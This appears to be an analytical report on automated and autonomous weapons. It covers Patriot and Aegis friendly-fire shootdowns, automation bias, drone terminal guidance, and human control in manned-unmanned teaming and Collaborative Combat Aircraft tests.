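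On land, defenders also have to worry about where their own bullets come down, so the US Army's version of the Phalanx, which protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, uses explosive bullets that destroy themselves in the air. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the system works with separate radars that detect an incoming round and calculate where it came from, and strobe lights warn people to take cover. The manufacturer's spokesman credited it with defeating 105 attacks in its first years in Iraq. That shows the system can work, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many attacks it failed to stop.

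The US government has since tried to get newer counter-drone systems into use faster. In March 2026, JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, adopted standard testing guidelines, which should make systems easier to compare. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change creates new risk. Officials can also approve a system provisionally if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

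Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Under it, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

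The Pentagon says the September memorandum does not change the existing rules on how forces use these systems, so it doesn't transfer the decision to fire from an operator to a machine. It does change the position of the officials who approve equipment, because they must sign an explanation if they refuse a request. Approving a passive sensor quickly carries little danger, but the safety of a gun that picks its own targets depends heavily on where its makers tested it. If the gun never fired at a friendly helicopter on a desert range, that may be because no helicopter came into view, so the test may not show whether the gun would be safe at a base near a busy airport.

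### Attack drones that finish the approach alone

Automation is also spreading to weapons that attack. Most drones in Ukraine still need a radio link and several people, and CSIS estimates that hitting a target with one first-person-view drone takes three to six. A pilot flies the drone using video from its camera, and a commander decides whether to attack. Jamming can cut the link at any point, and hills or the curve of the Earth can block it when the drone descends towards its target.

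Terminal guidance lets the drone complete the final approach without the link. In a typical design, the pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then searches each new video frame for the same pattern and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link fails 300 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the software steers without the pilot for the last 10 seconds.

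A drone that works this way is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the US directive, because a person chose the target and the software only tracks it. It would become an autonomous weapon if it flew to an area, searched its video for anything that looked like a tank, and attacked one that nobody had chosen. Both may use the same recognition software, since a program that can find tanks in a video can be used either to point them out to the pilot or to select one and attack it.

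CSIS says that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but that doesn't establish that the drones choose their own targets. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, likewise says that computer vision can speed up navigation or identification without making the whole weapon autonomous. CEPA's author adds that an engineer who worked on the Turkish Kargu-2 said privately that nobody had programmed it to attack without human supervision. The engineer should know but also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check the claim.

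Reacquiring a lost target falls between holding a target and choosing one. Suppose the pilot marks a tank, the link fails, and the tank disappears behind smoke. When the smoke clears, the camera shows two similar tanks, or a tank and a tractor. If the software stops tracking, the drone misses. If it picks whichever object best matches the stored pattern, the drone may attack something the pilot never selected. The drone's category under the directive depends on which of these the software does, and the drone's users may not know.

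### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous drone?

The CSIS paper is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous weapons. In describing the technology, it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, but the same passage also calls the V2U fully autonomous. In its recommendations, the paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

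The two statements may rely on different definitions. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a person gives the drone a goal and the drone does everything else, from planning its route and navigating without GPS to finding and identifying a target and choosing how to strike it. The US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. A V2U that followed a fixed route and attacked the first vehicle matching a stored description would meet that definition, as the Israeli Harpy does. Russia could therefore have fielded autonomous weapons without having achieved end-to-end autonomy.

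This would reconcile the statements, but it wouldn't show that either is true. The paper doesn't describe any strike in which a V2U chose its own target, or say how many V2Us Russia has used. The stronger claim also appears in the paper's argument that the United States should start experimenting, which a Russian lead helps support. In the paper's more detailed account of ordinary missions, a commander still decides on the attack.

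People probably still choose the targets in most drone strikes, while software increasingly helps to find them and to finish the approach. Russia may also be testing some drones that choose their own targets. The large crews that CSIS reports don't rule this out, because a few dozen such flights would hardly affect a description of typical missions. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, inspecting a captured drone wouldn't be enough to establish what it did in a particular strike. Investigators would also need its settings and flight records, or good evidence that it had already lost its link to its operator when it found the target.

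## How well do people supervise weapons that act in seconds?

A person supervising a fast weapon has to notice that it is about to make a mistake and stop it in time. The best evidence of how well people do this in combat comes from official inquiries into three shoot-downs. In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their computers wrongly reported enemy missiles. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's computer had tracked it accurately.

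### The Tornado

Early in the Iraq war, a Patriot computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by the way they fly and partly by their failure to answer the challenge. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the stored description drew on missiles from all over the world, which made it so broad that a Tornado coming down to land fitted it. The British board of inquiry thought a much narrower description, based on the threat from Iraq, would have been better.

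The jet would have been saved if its transponder had answered the encrypted challenge. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but it developed a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It also thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

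The crew had little information except the computer's conclusion. Patriot's screen shows such conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and this icon showed a missile coming straight at them. An icon shows what the computer has decided, but not how close it came to deciding otherwise.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board, which had the jet's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries, put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but it counts from when the computer classified the jet to when the jet was destroyed, so its figure includes the interceptor's flight. The board's figure is the best supported. The difference matters because in 10 seconds the crew could do little except accept or reject what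 the screen showed, but in a minute they might have asked the neighbouring battery whether a friendly aircraft was due.

The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits may not survive if the target really is an anti-radiation missile. US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Most of the eight contributory factors the British board listed arose before the crew saw the icon. For example, the planners of the Tornado's route home had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

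### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to keep it from firing. This contributed to the next loss, about a week later.

A Patriot computer reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant for the batteries to prepare, and either didn't know that they were in automatic mode or forgot that the launchers would fire once ready. The first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot of the F/A-18.

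Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the computer had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In his later account, radar interference had created a track where there was nothing. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If the later account is right, a better way of telling jets from missiles might not have helped, because the track on the screen wasn't the jet.

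An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair. The board knew the outcome when it judged that the evidence had been sufficient, and the director had done what his training and his commanders encouraged. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database.

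Between the two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. He mistook it for an enemy battery, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. Nobody was hurt. The mistake was much the same as in the two losses, although this time a person chose the target.

Patriot did well against the threat the Army had sent it to counter. The board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. The batteries fired at all nine, definitely stopping eight and probably stopping the ninth. Any change that would have saved the two jets has to be judged partly by how it would have affected those nine engagements.

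### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters, investigating reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. An Airbus took off from an airfield that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. The crew decided it was an F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it when it was 9 miles away. All 290 people on the Airbus died.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which can fire by itself, but people made the decision to fire, and they had longer to make it than the Patriot crews did. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents.

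The first official account included the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. The investigators found it had been climbing at no more than 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

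Trained operators reported that a climbing aircraft was descending partly because the Aegis screen showed an aircraft's height but not whether it was rising or falling. In the middle of a fight, operators had to compare readings from different moments and subtract them in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, told Ding that he had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. His managers reasonably objected that the screen had little space, that more information might overload the operators, and that the radar might not measure height precisely enough. They also said that the Navy had never asked for one.

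The crew may also have read data for the wrong aircraft. Vincennes was sharing its radar picture with another ship, and Aegis may have automatically replaced its own track number for the airliner with the other ship's. According to Ding, the old number was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked for an update under the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft, which was descending. This is a reconstruction, but it would explain why several people reported a descent.

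The official investigators preferred a psychological explanation called scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reinterpret or ignore whatever doesn't fit. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. All of these could have contributed. The errors about speed, height and course all made the airliner look more dangerous, as we would expect if scenario fulfilment played a part, but a mix-up of track numbers could produce some of the same errors without any bias.

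The rules of engagement made such an encounter more likely. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that President Reagan had authorised US ships that spring to engage Iranian warships attacking neutral merchant ships. Some accounts that Ding cites also blame the captain's aggressive pursuit of Iranian gunboats for part of the time pressure. The Department of Defense disciplined nobody, and its *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an order to withdraw the one administrative censure.

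General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have prevented both shootdowns. The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had doubted its computer more, but closer attention to the computer would probably have led the Vincennes crew to spare the airliner. More time is not enough by itself either, since the Vincennes crew had about four times as long as the Tornado board estimated for the Patriot crew and still shot down the airliner.

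Crews still make mistakes of this kind. In December 2024, an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and the Navy has since published its findings, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The ships were in real danger, and the jet's carrier later lost another F/A-18 overboard while manoeuvring to evade an incoming ballistic missile. A crew in that position has good reason to fear that an approaching object is a missile, which makes a friendly jet harder to recognise.

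### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The psychologist Norman Mackworth had studied this problem in the 1940s. He asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. His subjects at least knew that jumps would come, whereas a Patriot operator may serve for years without seeing the computer make a serious mistake.

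Devitt suggests that an uncrewed vehicle on a long, slow mission should alert a person only when something changes. This works for a boat crossing an ocean at a few knots, because the person still has time to assess the situation. It is less useful to an air-defence crew, who may have only seconds left when the alert comes.

An operator who isn't doing the tracking also loses her own awareness of what is in the sky. For 12 years before the Iraq war, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. When the alarm sounds, such an officer has to work out which aircraft are nearby and where they are going before she can judge whether the computer is right. Hawley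 thinks Vane's minute of panic is largely this effort to catch up.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a simulated flight task published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, these participants missed it more often than people who had only the instruments. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

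People can distrust a machine too much as well. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The experiment suggests that a short introduction to a new system could make its operators worse supervisors. But the participants were members of the public and were in no danger. We can't use either experiment to estimate how often a trained crew under attack would accept a false alarm.

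Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot's computer misclassifying aircraft, but that operator training never included this information. Crews who had heard only that the system was reliable, and had seen nothing to contradict this, were reasonable to trust it. Much of the fault lay with people who had the test results, though the term "over-trust" can make it sound like a weakness of the operators.

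Organisations can make the problem worse by treating an operator's presence as control. Hawley says that developers and commanders confidently claimed human control over Patriot even when this meant little more than having somebody at the console. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. By this standard, a weapon can be fully automatic even with a person on the loop or in it.

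### What better training and displays can do

Training is the most attractive remedy because it takes no time during an engagement. The Army's investigators criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment. A crew that has practised only the standard sequence will be fast and confident in a standard case, but will probably act just as fast in an unusual one that calls for judgment.

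The Army changed its training after 2003. Trainees now work through incidents like the two shoot-downs and learn how to query the computer about its classifications. Hawley considers this progress, but he wrote in 2017 that courses were hardly any longer and that crews still moved on before they were proficient. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews completed their training events without reaching the performance goals, and simulated friendly-fire shoot-downs like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. Similar incidents continued in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. So modest improvements weren't enough, but we don't know how well crews would do with the long, demanding training that Hawley recommends, because the Army hasn't tried it.

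Realistic exercises are also hard to arrange. According to Ding, US government auditors reported in 1988 that Aegis crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of a test attack beforehand, partly because other aircraft left the test area shortly before it began. Such a test can measure how well a crew responds to an attack it expects, but not whether the crew would have noticed one after a quiet night or held fire if an airliner had appeared instead.

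Better displays can save time, at least when they do work that operators would otherwise do in their heads. An arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have spared the Vincennes crew a calculation. After the shoot-down, the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The arrow wouldn't have helped anyone who had called up the wrong aircraft, because it would have correctly shown the Navy jet descending.

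A screen could also show a confidence score for each alarm. In principle, the operator could use the scores to decide which alarms to check, but this works only if the score falls when the computer is likely to be wrong. The Tornado met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a score based on those criteria would probably have been high and might have made the crew even readier to fire. A more useful display would have listed the evidence: the object is descending, it hasn't answered the encrypted challenge, and this battery has not loaded the unencrypted codes. The last item would have shown the crew that the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. Reading the list takes several seconds, though, so it is more practical for a crew with a minute to decide than for a crew with 9 seconds.

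Another option is to involve more people in the decision. The Army tried moving Patriot's firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team can watch more of the sky and is more likely to include someone who knows about a returning friendly aircraft. But the Vincennes had such a centre, and its members repeated one another's mistake. Hawley also points out that the Army first had to show the larger team could decide quickly enough.

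### Pauses and second looks

A forced pause prevents a crew from firing on its first impression. It might have saved the Tornado, whose flight path was about to change. A 10-second pause would have taken a sixth of the minute the crew had. The same pause would have been too long for the ship in the earlier example, which had 9 seconds to decide about a supersonic missile.

A pause is useful only if the crew learns something during it. If the Patriot crew had waited, they would have received new information without any effort, because the radar kept tracking the jet. The Vincennes crew had four minutes and accurate data on their screens, and still became convinced that they were under attack. They needed something to make them doubt that, such as a colleague whose job was to argue that the aircraft was an airliner.

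The second look that commanders introduced after the Tornado shootdown gave the director a pause but didn't make clear what he was deciding, because the order to ready the launchers didn't mention firing. If the procedure had required him to say "engage" and name the target, which would have taken a second or two, he would have known that he was deciding whether to fire. He might have given the order anyway, because he still wouldn't have known that the missile was false.

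### When time runs out

The crews' task was harder because real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board compared 9 ballistic-missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but the batteries made only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles, a worrying share of even a very accurate computer's alarms will be false.

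Suppose crews face 220 alarms, 180 from real missiles and 40 from friendly aircraft, the same proportion as in those 11 engagements. A careful check catches 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the real missiles. For simplicity, assume every interceptor hits and every missile the crew dismisses gets through. Apart from the proportion of false alarms, the numbers are invented.

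| What the crew does | Friendly aircraft destroyed | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 40 | 0 |
| Checks every alarm | 8 | 18 |
| Has time to check half, and the system fires on the rest | 24 | 9 |
| Has time to check half, and the system holds fire on the rest | 4 | 99 |

Checking every alarm saves 32 aircraft but lets 18 missiles through. Whether this is worth it depends on where the missiles are going and what they carry. If the crew can check only half the alarms, the outcome depends mostly on what the system does when the crew doesn't respond. Holding fire in those cases saves 20 more aircraft than firing does, but lets 90 more missiles through.

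The best default also changes with the battle. In 2003, there were many friendly aircraft and few missiles in the sky, which favours holding fire unless a person approves. The Defense Science Board accordingly recommended giving operators more control. In a saturation attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, the same default would save hardly anyone and could get the crew killed. Hawley warns that operators who supervise such a fight too closely can prevent the system from keeping up. A single setting for a whole campaign will be wrong for part of it. But changing the setting during the fight takes time, and the crew must remember which setting it chose, which the tactical director in the F/A-18 case apparently did not.

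After the second shoot-down, the Air Force chose a policy close to the one in the table's last row. It forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have let any through.

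## How do crewed and uncrewed vehicles divide the work?

The Patriot crews and the crew of USS Vincennes worked close to their own sensors and weapons. A manned-unmanned team spreads sensors and weapons across vehicles. One vehicle may find the target, another may fire at it, and the person who decides may sit in a third. This can keep people further from danger, but passing information between the vehicles takes time, and the person who approves a shot may know the target only through another vehicle's sensors.

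In a study in Williams and Scharre's volume, Canadian defence researchers asked which jobs suit the uncrewed aircraft. Experts rated eight roles from 0 (no use) to 3 (very useful) at each step of a fighter's missions. In air combat, an uncrewed aircraft that served as a sensor scored 3 for detecting, identifying and engaging targets and for checking the damage afterwards. One that carried weapons scored 3 for deterring and engaging, and 0 for everything else. Relaying radio messages was the only role the experts found at least slightly useful at every step of every mission.

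These ratings describe an ideal aircraft, which the researchers assumed would be autonomous enough to spare the pilot extra work. They did not consider cost or law. The study therefore suggests which jobs are worth giving to an uncrewed aircraft, but not whether it can do them.

### The Apache and its drones

The first working teams used the uncrewed aircraft for surveillance. From 2007, ground stations relayed drone video to helicopter pilots, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming* (2014). By 2012, crews of the newest Apache attack helicopter were steering a Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, in operational tests. Older Apaches could receive streaming video, according to AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012).

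In 2014 the Army tested the same kind of control with the Shadow, a smaller reconnaissance drone. An operator at a ground station flew the drone first and then passed control to the Apache's crew, who could change the drone's route and point its sensors and laser. "Shadow is the scout. Apache is the killer," said Doug Wolfe, an official on the project. The helicopter could stay behind a hill while the drone looked over it. The ground operator remained part of the team, and one of Wolfe's colleagues described that person as a third crew member for the Apache.

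NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines five levels of interoperability, based on how much of a drone's capability another unit can use. The levels run from receiving data indirectly to launching and recovering the drone, according to GlobalSpec's description of the guide to the standard. The standard also defines the messages that pass between a control station and a drone, so that a station built for one type of drone can work with others. The station can be in another aircraft, according to NATO's draft of the third edition.

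| Level | What the crew can do | Apache example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data through someone else | A ground station relays video |
| 2 | Receive data directly from the drone | The helicopter has its own video receiver |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera or laser | The pilot aims the Shadow's laser |
| 4 | Also control the drone's flight, but not its launch or recovery | The crew steers the Gray Eagle |
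| 5 | Also launch and recover the drone | None with these drones, which ground crews launch |

At levels 1 and 2, the helicopter crew can respond to what the drone detects but must ask the drone's operator to redirect it. From level 3, the crew can control part of the drone directly, which is faster than explaining over the radio that it wants to see a particular truck behind a particular building.

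In an October 2020 test in Utah, three aircraft shared the work of one attack. An Apache pilot took level 3 control of an uncrewed Shadow and aimed its laser at a target on the ground. An uncrewed Gray Eagle then fired a laser-guided Hellfire missile, which hit the target more than 15,000 feet below, according to the U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG*. The Apache crew decided where to point the laser, while the uncrewed aircraft supplied the sensor and the missile.

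The levels do not measure autonomy, since a crew with level 4 control might steer the drone by hand or send it a list of points to fly through. They also do not show who may fire, because NATO counts both weapons and cameras as part of the payload. NATO cautions that equipment that meets the standard may still not work well together in practice, because the standard does not cover the operators' skill or the procedures for sharing a drone.

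The Army sent a squadron to Iraq that teamed Apache helicopters with its own Shadow drones. Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* quotes Army officials as saying the drones had made a "significant impact", though the officials were judging their own programme. The Army has since given up the Shadow, and it has far more Apaches than Gray Eagle drones. Apache crews are therefore more likely, for now, to team up with each other, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*. In an exercise in South Korea, one pilot hovered behind a hilltop and used video from another Apache to hit a target he never saw directly. The other crew had to fly within 4 km of the target, taking a risk that a drone would otherwise have taken.

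The Army now wants Apaches to carry small drones and launch them in flight, so crews wouldn't have to wait for a ground unit to lend them one. Skelley (2026), in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*, describes a launcher for drones that scout, jam or strike. The Army planned to field the launcher by late 2026.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a two-person Apache crew and needs an uncrewed aircraft fast enough to keep up. The US Air Force is trying to provide one with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both into production and dropped the prototype prefix "Y" from their names, though most reports still use the old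 ones.

Two layers of software control each aircraft. The flight software moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics. If the pilot tells the aircraft to search an area, mission autonomy picks the route and decides where to point the sensors, and the flight software makes the aircraft follow that route. Because the layers are separate, engineers can change the tactics without rewriting the flight software.

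The separation also lets the Air Force buy mission autonomy from a company that didn't build the aircraft. It has admitted six companies to a pool of suppliers, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing first, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its forces the combat capability they need. A government-owned architecture defines how the software connects to the aircraft, so the Air Force can move software from one aircraft type to another. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had used this architecture to put government-owned autonomy software on both prototypes.

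The Canadian researchers warned that a military that buys a drone with built-in autonomy accepts the manufacturer's assumptions about how to use it. A common architecture reduces that dependence, but it also means that two aircraft of the same model may behave differently, as when a YFQ-44A running Shield AI's software responds to an ambush differently from one running Anduril's. Test results for one combination don't automatically apply to the other, and a pilot who has learned to predict how the aircraft behaves may misjudge it after its software changes.

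How much direction the software needs depends partly on where the person directing it sits. An operator on the ground can give the uncrewed jet most of her attention, but the F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026 was alone in the cockpit and also had to fly her own jet. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* reports that Boeing has discussed controlling CCA from the back seat of the F-15EX, a two-seat fighter, and argues that CCA must lighten the load on already overworked fighter crews.

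A useful cockpit interface can't ask the pilot for a steering command every few seconds, because she would then have to fly two aircraft at once and would fly both badly. She needs to be able to give a short order, such as to search an area or attack a particular track, and then look away. The display also has to show the software's next planned action early enough for her to object.

### How many, and at what price?

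The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade and has a long-term goal of about 1,000. By September 2026, its plans included at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). For fiscal year 2027, it requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft, $150 million for advance purchases for the following year, and $1.37 billion for research and development. These amounts add up to about $2.52 billion, but Stassis gives the total as $2.37 billion, probably because that figure leaves out the advance purchases.

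The Air Force hasn't disclosed the value of the production contracts. According to *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the planned price is about a third of an F-35's. That would make a CCA cheap enough to send somewhere too dangerous for a pilot, but too expensive to use only once like a small attack drone. Planned prices of this kind also tend to rise. The Canadian researchers quote a 2013 document in which the Pentagon said the cost of its uncrewed systems had "grown to rival" that of crewed ones.

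### Missile tests

Both American designs have fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, but only at digital targets, which exist only as data. Such a test can show that an order reaches the aircraft and that the missile leaves it safely, but not that the team would find a real enemy or that the missile would hit one.

In Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A's missile launch in July 2026, the aircraft took off, the company's software took in a track of the target, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired (45eNord.ca, *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120*, 2026). *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (New Atlas, 2026) adds that the operator was on the ground and says the software sought out the target and locked on to it. Anduril said only that the software took in a track, which it may have received from another system.

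The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing a missile from its internal weapons bay, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Carrying missiles inside makes the aircraft harder to see on radar. Both types were due to join the Air Force's existing aircraft in December for an exercise called Emerald Flag.

Australia went further in one respect on 8 December 2025, when an MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed there, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a live AIM-120 missile, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Two crewed aircraft also took part, an E-7A Wedgetail (an airliner-sized radar plane) and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter. That June, one E-7A had controlled two Ghost Bats on a mission against a simulated target, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120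 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

Ten days before the Australian shot, the Turkish company Baykar claimed that its Kizilelma jet had downed an aerial target with a long-range missile. If that is true, the Kizilelma made the first such kill, before the Ghost Bat. But a kill by one uncrewed jet is little evidence of how well it would work with a crewed one. The Australian test is more useful here because Boeing and the Australian air force described what each aircraft did.

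### One engagement, step by step

The three Australian aircraft took off from different places, and an operator on the E-7A then took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat. According to Forecast International's *Ghost Bat Goes Lethal* (2025), the Super Hornet tracked the target and shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its own flight path, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

| Step | Who or what did it | Machine speed? |
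|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Super Hornet's sensors | Yes |
| Identify | Super Hornet's sensors, probably with its crew | Partly |
| Share the track | Data links | Yes |
| Assign the target to the Ghost Bat | Probably the E-7A operator | No |
| Move into position | Ghost Bat's software | Yes |
| Authorise the shot | E-7A operator | No |
| Release the missile | Ghost Bat | Yes |
| Home in | Missile | Yes |
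| Abort | E-7A operator, by refusing or withdrawing approval before launch | No |

The published accounts are vague on the two points marked "probably", and they describe no way to call the missile back after launch. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but the E-7A operator's last reliable chance to stop this attack seems to have been before launch.

The team at Woomera, the Australian range, was not under fire, so it could take its time. Suppose instead, using invented figures throughout, that two enemy fighters fly head-on towards two Ghost Bats. They start 60 km away, and the distance shrinks by 550 metres per second. The Ghost Bats can fire from 35 km and the enemy from 30 km. The Super Hornet crew needs 20 seconds to identify each fighter, one after the other. The E-7A operator then needs 5 seconds to assign the target, the Ghost Bat needs 10 seconds to get into position,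 and the operator needs another 5 seconds to authorise the shot.

The team is ready to attack the first fighter after 40 seconds, about 5 seconds before it comes within range. But the Super Hornet crew has only just identified the second fighter by then, so the second Ghost Bat can't fire until the 60-second mark. At that point the enemy is 27 km away and could have fired about 5 seconds earlier.

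People account for 30 of the 40 seconds that each target takes, but the team could fire first without hurrying them. If each Ghost Bat moved into position while the crew was still identifying its target, the second shot would be ready after 50 seconds, when the enemy was still more than 30 km away. Moving an aircraft is easier to hand over than firing, because the operator can still call the aircraft back. But in a tense situation where nobody has fired yet, the other side may see a jet moving into a firing position and conclude that an attack has begun.

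If the team doesn't make this change and the second enemy fires as soon as it can, the missile arrives in 24 seconds, assuming it and the Ghost Bat approach each other at 1,250 metres per second. The software could turn the aircraft away immediately, but the Ghost Bat may have to keep facing the enemy for another 5 seconds to get its own shot. The right choice depends on whether the team needs the Ghost Bat or the kill more. An operator would have to weigh this while authorising a shot, or somebody would have to set the priority in the software beforehand.

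### Who looks at the target?

In the Australian test, a crewed fighter tracked the target. This probably gave the E-7A operator better reason to approve the shot, since a trained crew was near enough to question what the sensors showed. But air forces want uncrewed jets largely to keep crewed ones out of danger. The further back the crewed fighter stays, the more the team must rely on the uncrewed jet's sensors and software to identify the enemy. The person who authorises the shot may then be looking at an icon, as the Patriot crew was when it fired on the Tornado.

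An operator could also give approval in advance. The US Air Force's release on the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that the decision to fire "remains exclusively with a human operator". But it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

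These statements are consistent if the pilot picks a target and the software then handles the arming, timing and release. White's phrase could also describe a pilot who marks out an area and a type of aircraft and lets the jet attack whatever fits. Under the US definitions, the jet would be semi-autonomous in the first case and an autonomous weapon in the second. Anduril's account of the test supports the first reading, because the operator told the aircraft to engage a target that the software already had. The Air Force could still move towards the second without changing the hardware, by letting pilots define broader parameters.

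### What the tests have demonstrated

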